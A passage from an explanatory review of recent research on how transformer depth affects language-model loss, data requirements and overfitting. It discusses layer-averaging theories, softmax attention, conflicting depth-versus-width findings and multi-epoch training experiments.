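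By this formula, a deeper model needs fewer tokens to reach a given loss. If the depth term is 0.1 nats and the data term is 0.2, doubling the number of layers cuts the depth term to about 0.05. The data term can then rise to 0.25 without changing the total, and a data term of 0.25 takes less than half as many tokens as one of 0.2.

But this answer is built into the formula, which has no term in which depth and data interact. If deeper models learned more slowly from each token, the fit would not directly show it. Liu and colleagues say that the interplay of width, depth and data still needs study. The deeper Chinchilla models are also generally wider, so the effects of depth and width are hard to separate.

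To find out what the layers do, Liu and colleagues measured how far each one turns the vector that represents a token. In Pythia-410m, a 24-layer model, the first and last layers turned it by almost 90 degrees, and each layer in between turned it by about 26 degrees. This pattern held for 99.6% of tokens, and most of the exceptions were the first tokens of documents. In deeper models, the angle per layer was smaller, roughly in inverse proportion to the number of layers.

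This isn't what one would expect if each layer handled its own level of structure, as in the Random Hierarchy Model. Simple inputs would then need only the first few layers, and a deeper model would add new stages after the old ones. Liu and colleagues considered two other explanations:

- **Small steps along a smooth path.** The layers approximate a differential equation. Each of the L steps has an error of order 1/L². If the errors are independent, they add up to about √L/L², or L^(−3/2). Near its minimum, the loss grows as the square of the error, so it falls as 1/L³.
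- **Averaging.** Each layer makes its own rough attempt at the whole transformation and contributes an error of order 1/L. Independent errors add up to about √L/L, or 1/√L, so the loss falls as 1/L.

Liu and colleagues trained small residual networks with 6 to 48 layers to imitate a random network with 128. When its 128 layers were identical, which makes its path smooth, the exponent rose toward 3 as training went on. When they were independent, the exponent stayed near 1 and the layers behaved much like those in language models. The researchers concluded that most layers in language models probably average out errors, though they couldn't rule out other causes. They also think layers may form groups with different functions, with averaging inside each group.

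### A possible cause in attention

In *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity in Attention*, Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked why layers would act like an average. The earlier *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression* (Bordelon, Letey and Pehlevan, 2025) covers linear attention, in which every earlier token contributes in proportion to its similarity to the current one. In this setting, how fast loss falls with depth depends on how the data's variation is spread over different directions. Real language models use softmax, a nonlinear function that can put almost all the weight on a few tokens.

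Peng and colleagues gave small models a list of labeled vectors and a new vector, and the models had to average the labels of the two listed vectors most similar to the new one. With linear attention, the loss stopped improving once the models had one or two layers, but with softmax attention it kept falling as layers were added. The part of the softmax loss that depended on depth shrank roughly as 1/L, where L is the number of layers, for every kind of data they tried.

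In their simplified model, each layer makes its own prediction from the same list, and the output is the average. The loss is then exactly

C + (A − C)/L,

where A is the average squared error of a single layer's prediction and C is the average product of two different layers' errors. If A is 3 and C is 1, the loss is 3 with one layer, 1.2 with ten and 1.02 with a hundred. Averaging removes the errors that differ between layers and leaves the ones they share.

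The setup partly builds in this result. The list doesn't change from layer to layer, so later layers can't use anything earlier layers have computed about it. Peng and colleagues saw similar signs of 1/L scaling when they let the list change and made the model more like a standard transformer, but they tested only tasks of this kind. Their analysis doesn't cover how depth interacts with dataset size.

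### A 64-layer model that did worse than a 32-layer one

Fahim and Karim (2026), in *The Depth Delusion*, argue that beyond a certain depth, extra layers make a language model worse. They report results for 30 transformers with 2 to 80 layers. These are the 12 large ones:

| Approximate weights | Layers and loss |
|---|---|
| 1 billion | 12: 2.847, 24: 2.821, 48: 2.839, 64: 2.897, 80: 2.978 |
| 3 billion | 16: 2.553, 24: 2.534, 40: 2.519, 56: 2.585, 72: 2.681 |
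| 7 billion | 32: 2.298, 64: 2.417 |

In the last row, the 32-layer model has 6.86 billion weights and the 64-layer model has 6.38 billion. The 0.12-nat difference in loss means the typical probability of the correct token fell from about 10% to 9%. This difference is 5% of the loss, close to the few percent that Kaplan and colleagues called a weak effect of shape.

It isn't clear that all 30 models were trained in full. Fahim and Karim report using 6.4 billion training tokens for each of the 18 small models and "up to 140B" for the large ones. They include log entries for only four runs, all of large models. The two largest models ran for about 67,000 steps, or 17.6 billion tokens at the stated batch size. Batches eight times as large would bring the total to 140 billion, but the paper doesn't mention any. Another table lists a different width for the 64-layer model and 7.08 billion weights.

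Each shape had one run, and all runs used the same random seed. The quoted standard errors come from variation near the end of a run, so they don't show how much the result would change if the run were repeated. Differences of 0.12 to 0.16 nats may well be real. At a width of 512, though, the loss was 3.435 with 16 layers, 3.468 with 24 and 3.441 with 32, and differences that small could easily be chance.

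Overfitting is an unlikely cause. The models trained on each token only once, so the reported training loss was measured on new text. Fahim and Karim blame vanishing gradients, an optimization problem. But their best-fitting formula doesn't support this for the 64-layer model. At that model's width, it predicts that the gradient falls by a factor of e over roughly 68 layers, so the gradient in the first layer would still be about 40% as large as in the last.

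Other training problems are possible. Fahim and Karim used the same peak learning rate for every shape, and a rate that suits 32 layers may not suit 64. They also left out methods that stabilize very deep transformers, and they acknowledge that these methods could raise the useful depth. The deeper model might also catch up if trained on more tokens, but testing that would take longer runs at both depths.

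One paper's practical rule is never to use more layers than about 2.5 times the natural logarithm of the width. That would limit the paper's 3-billion-weight model to 19 layers, but the model has 40 and did best in its group.

Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws*, found much larger preferred depths in small models. They compared 152 shapes with 0.3 to 50 million weights. The best depth rose from 6 layers for the smallest models to 20 at 10 million weights and 40 at 50 million. The 2026 results therefore give conflicting advice on how to make a model ten times larger:

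| Source | Multiply depth by | Multiply width by |
|---|---|---|
| Fahim and Karim | 1.4 | 2.7 |
| Liu and colleagues | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Sun and colleagues | 2.9 | 1.9 |

The first row has the weakest support. Fahim and Karim derive it without their penalty for excess depth. The loss then depends only on the numbers of weights and tokens, so nothing in the formula favors width over depth. The results of Sun and colleagues come from small models that read text one byte at a time and may not hold for larger ones.

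### Experiments that vary both depth and data

Testing whether a deeper language model needs more tokens requires varying depth and the number of tokens independently, which few experiments do. Sun and colleagues gave larger models more text, so their deepest models also tended to be trained on the most. *Hardware Co-Design Scaling Laws via Roofline Modelling for On-Device LLMs* (2026) covers 170 models of many shapes, but all were trained on 10 billion tokens. Schwethelm, Rueckert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, varied the number of tokens over 116 runs but kept the depth at 20 layers, some of which reused the same weights.

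*Gemstones* is the largest experiment that varies both depth and the amount of training data. It has 22 models with 50 million to 2 billion weights and 3 to 80 layers. McLeish and colleagues trained each model on 350 billion tokens and saved a copy every 2 billion, so anyone can compare shallow and deep models after the same amount of text.

For the same amount of computation, the deeper models had lower loss. McLeish and colleagues also found that accuracy on standard tests rose with depth when they tested copies saved after 200 to 350 billion tokens. Computation per token depends mainly on the number of weights, so models of the same size given equal computation are trained on roughly the same number of tokens. The result therefore suggests that deeper models don't need more text, at least within this range. The deeper models did take considerably longer to train with common open-source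 software.

McLeish and colleagues report these results per unit of computation and per hour of training. A direct answer to whether deeper models need more data would compare the number of tokens each depth needs to reach the same loss, which can be calculated from their saved models.

### Reading the same text many times

When text is scarce, developers can train on it repeatedly, which makes overfitting possible again. Yan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More*, found that for up to about five passes, repeated text helped nearly as much as new text. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, trained models on 200 million tokens and found that too many passes or too many weights increased the loss. They varied model size but did not vary depth on its own.

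*A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (Yang, Miao and Bordelon, 2026) comes closest to testing depth directly. They trained 18 transformers for 40 passes over the same 100 million tokens. Sixteen of them had 6, 12, 18 or 24 layers and one of four widths, and the other two had 48 and 60 layers at a width of 768. The loss on new text fell at first and then rose, while the training loss kept falling.

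For each model, Yang and colleagues recorded the lowest loss on new text and the number of passes it took to get there. They fitted both as powers of depth and width:

lowest loss − 1.25 ∝ L^(−0.030)·h^(−0.044)

best number of passes ∝ L^(−0.34)·h^(−0.61)

Deeper models reached a lower loss but began to overfit sooner. Doubling the depth at the same width cut the best number of passes over the training data by about 21%. Most of this drop comes from the extra weights. Quadrupling the depth while halving the width keeps the number of weights the same, and lowers the best number of passes by only about 4%.

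In a separate experiment with 12-layer models, Yang and colleagues varied the amount of text from 10 to 100 million tokens. The amount by which the lowest loss exceeded 1.25 fell as m^(−0.17), where m is the number of tokens. If the same rate holds at other depths, doubling the depth at a fixed width lowers the loss about as much as adding 13% more text. A deeper model would then need slightly less text to reach the same loss, provided training stops at the right time. The ranking could be different if every model trained for all 40 passes.

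The advantage of extra layers is smaller and less certain when the number of weights is held fixed. At about 170 million weights, the 24-layer model reached a loss of 3.86, while a 6-layer model twice as wide reached 3.92. The fitted formula predicts only about half of this difference, and each shape was trained only once.

Averaging several models lowered loss more than making one model deeper or wider, given the same training text. Yang and colleagues trained four copies of a model from different random starting weights and averaged their outputs. Across several model sizes, the averaged outputs had a loss 0.12 to 0.20 nats lower than a single deeper or wider model with as many weights as the four combined. For example, four 12-layer models have about as many weights as one 48-layer model of the same width. If extra layers in a language model mainly average out errors, separate models may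 do this better when text is scarce.

In the image networks of 2021, loss fell and then rose as depth increased. Yang and colleagues' fit has no such turning point up to 60 layers, but it is for models stopped at their best pass through the text. Their models also had no weight decay, and *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* reports that smaller batches and rearranging the documents on each pass can reduce overfitting. Adding weight decay or making these changes could affect deep and shallow models differently. Yang and colleagues trained the full set of depths only on 100 million tokens, so the experiment can't show whether the advantage of extra layers would shrink or reverse with 10 million.
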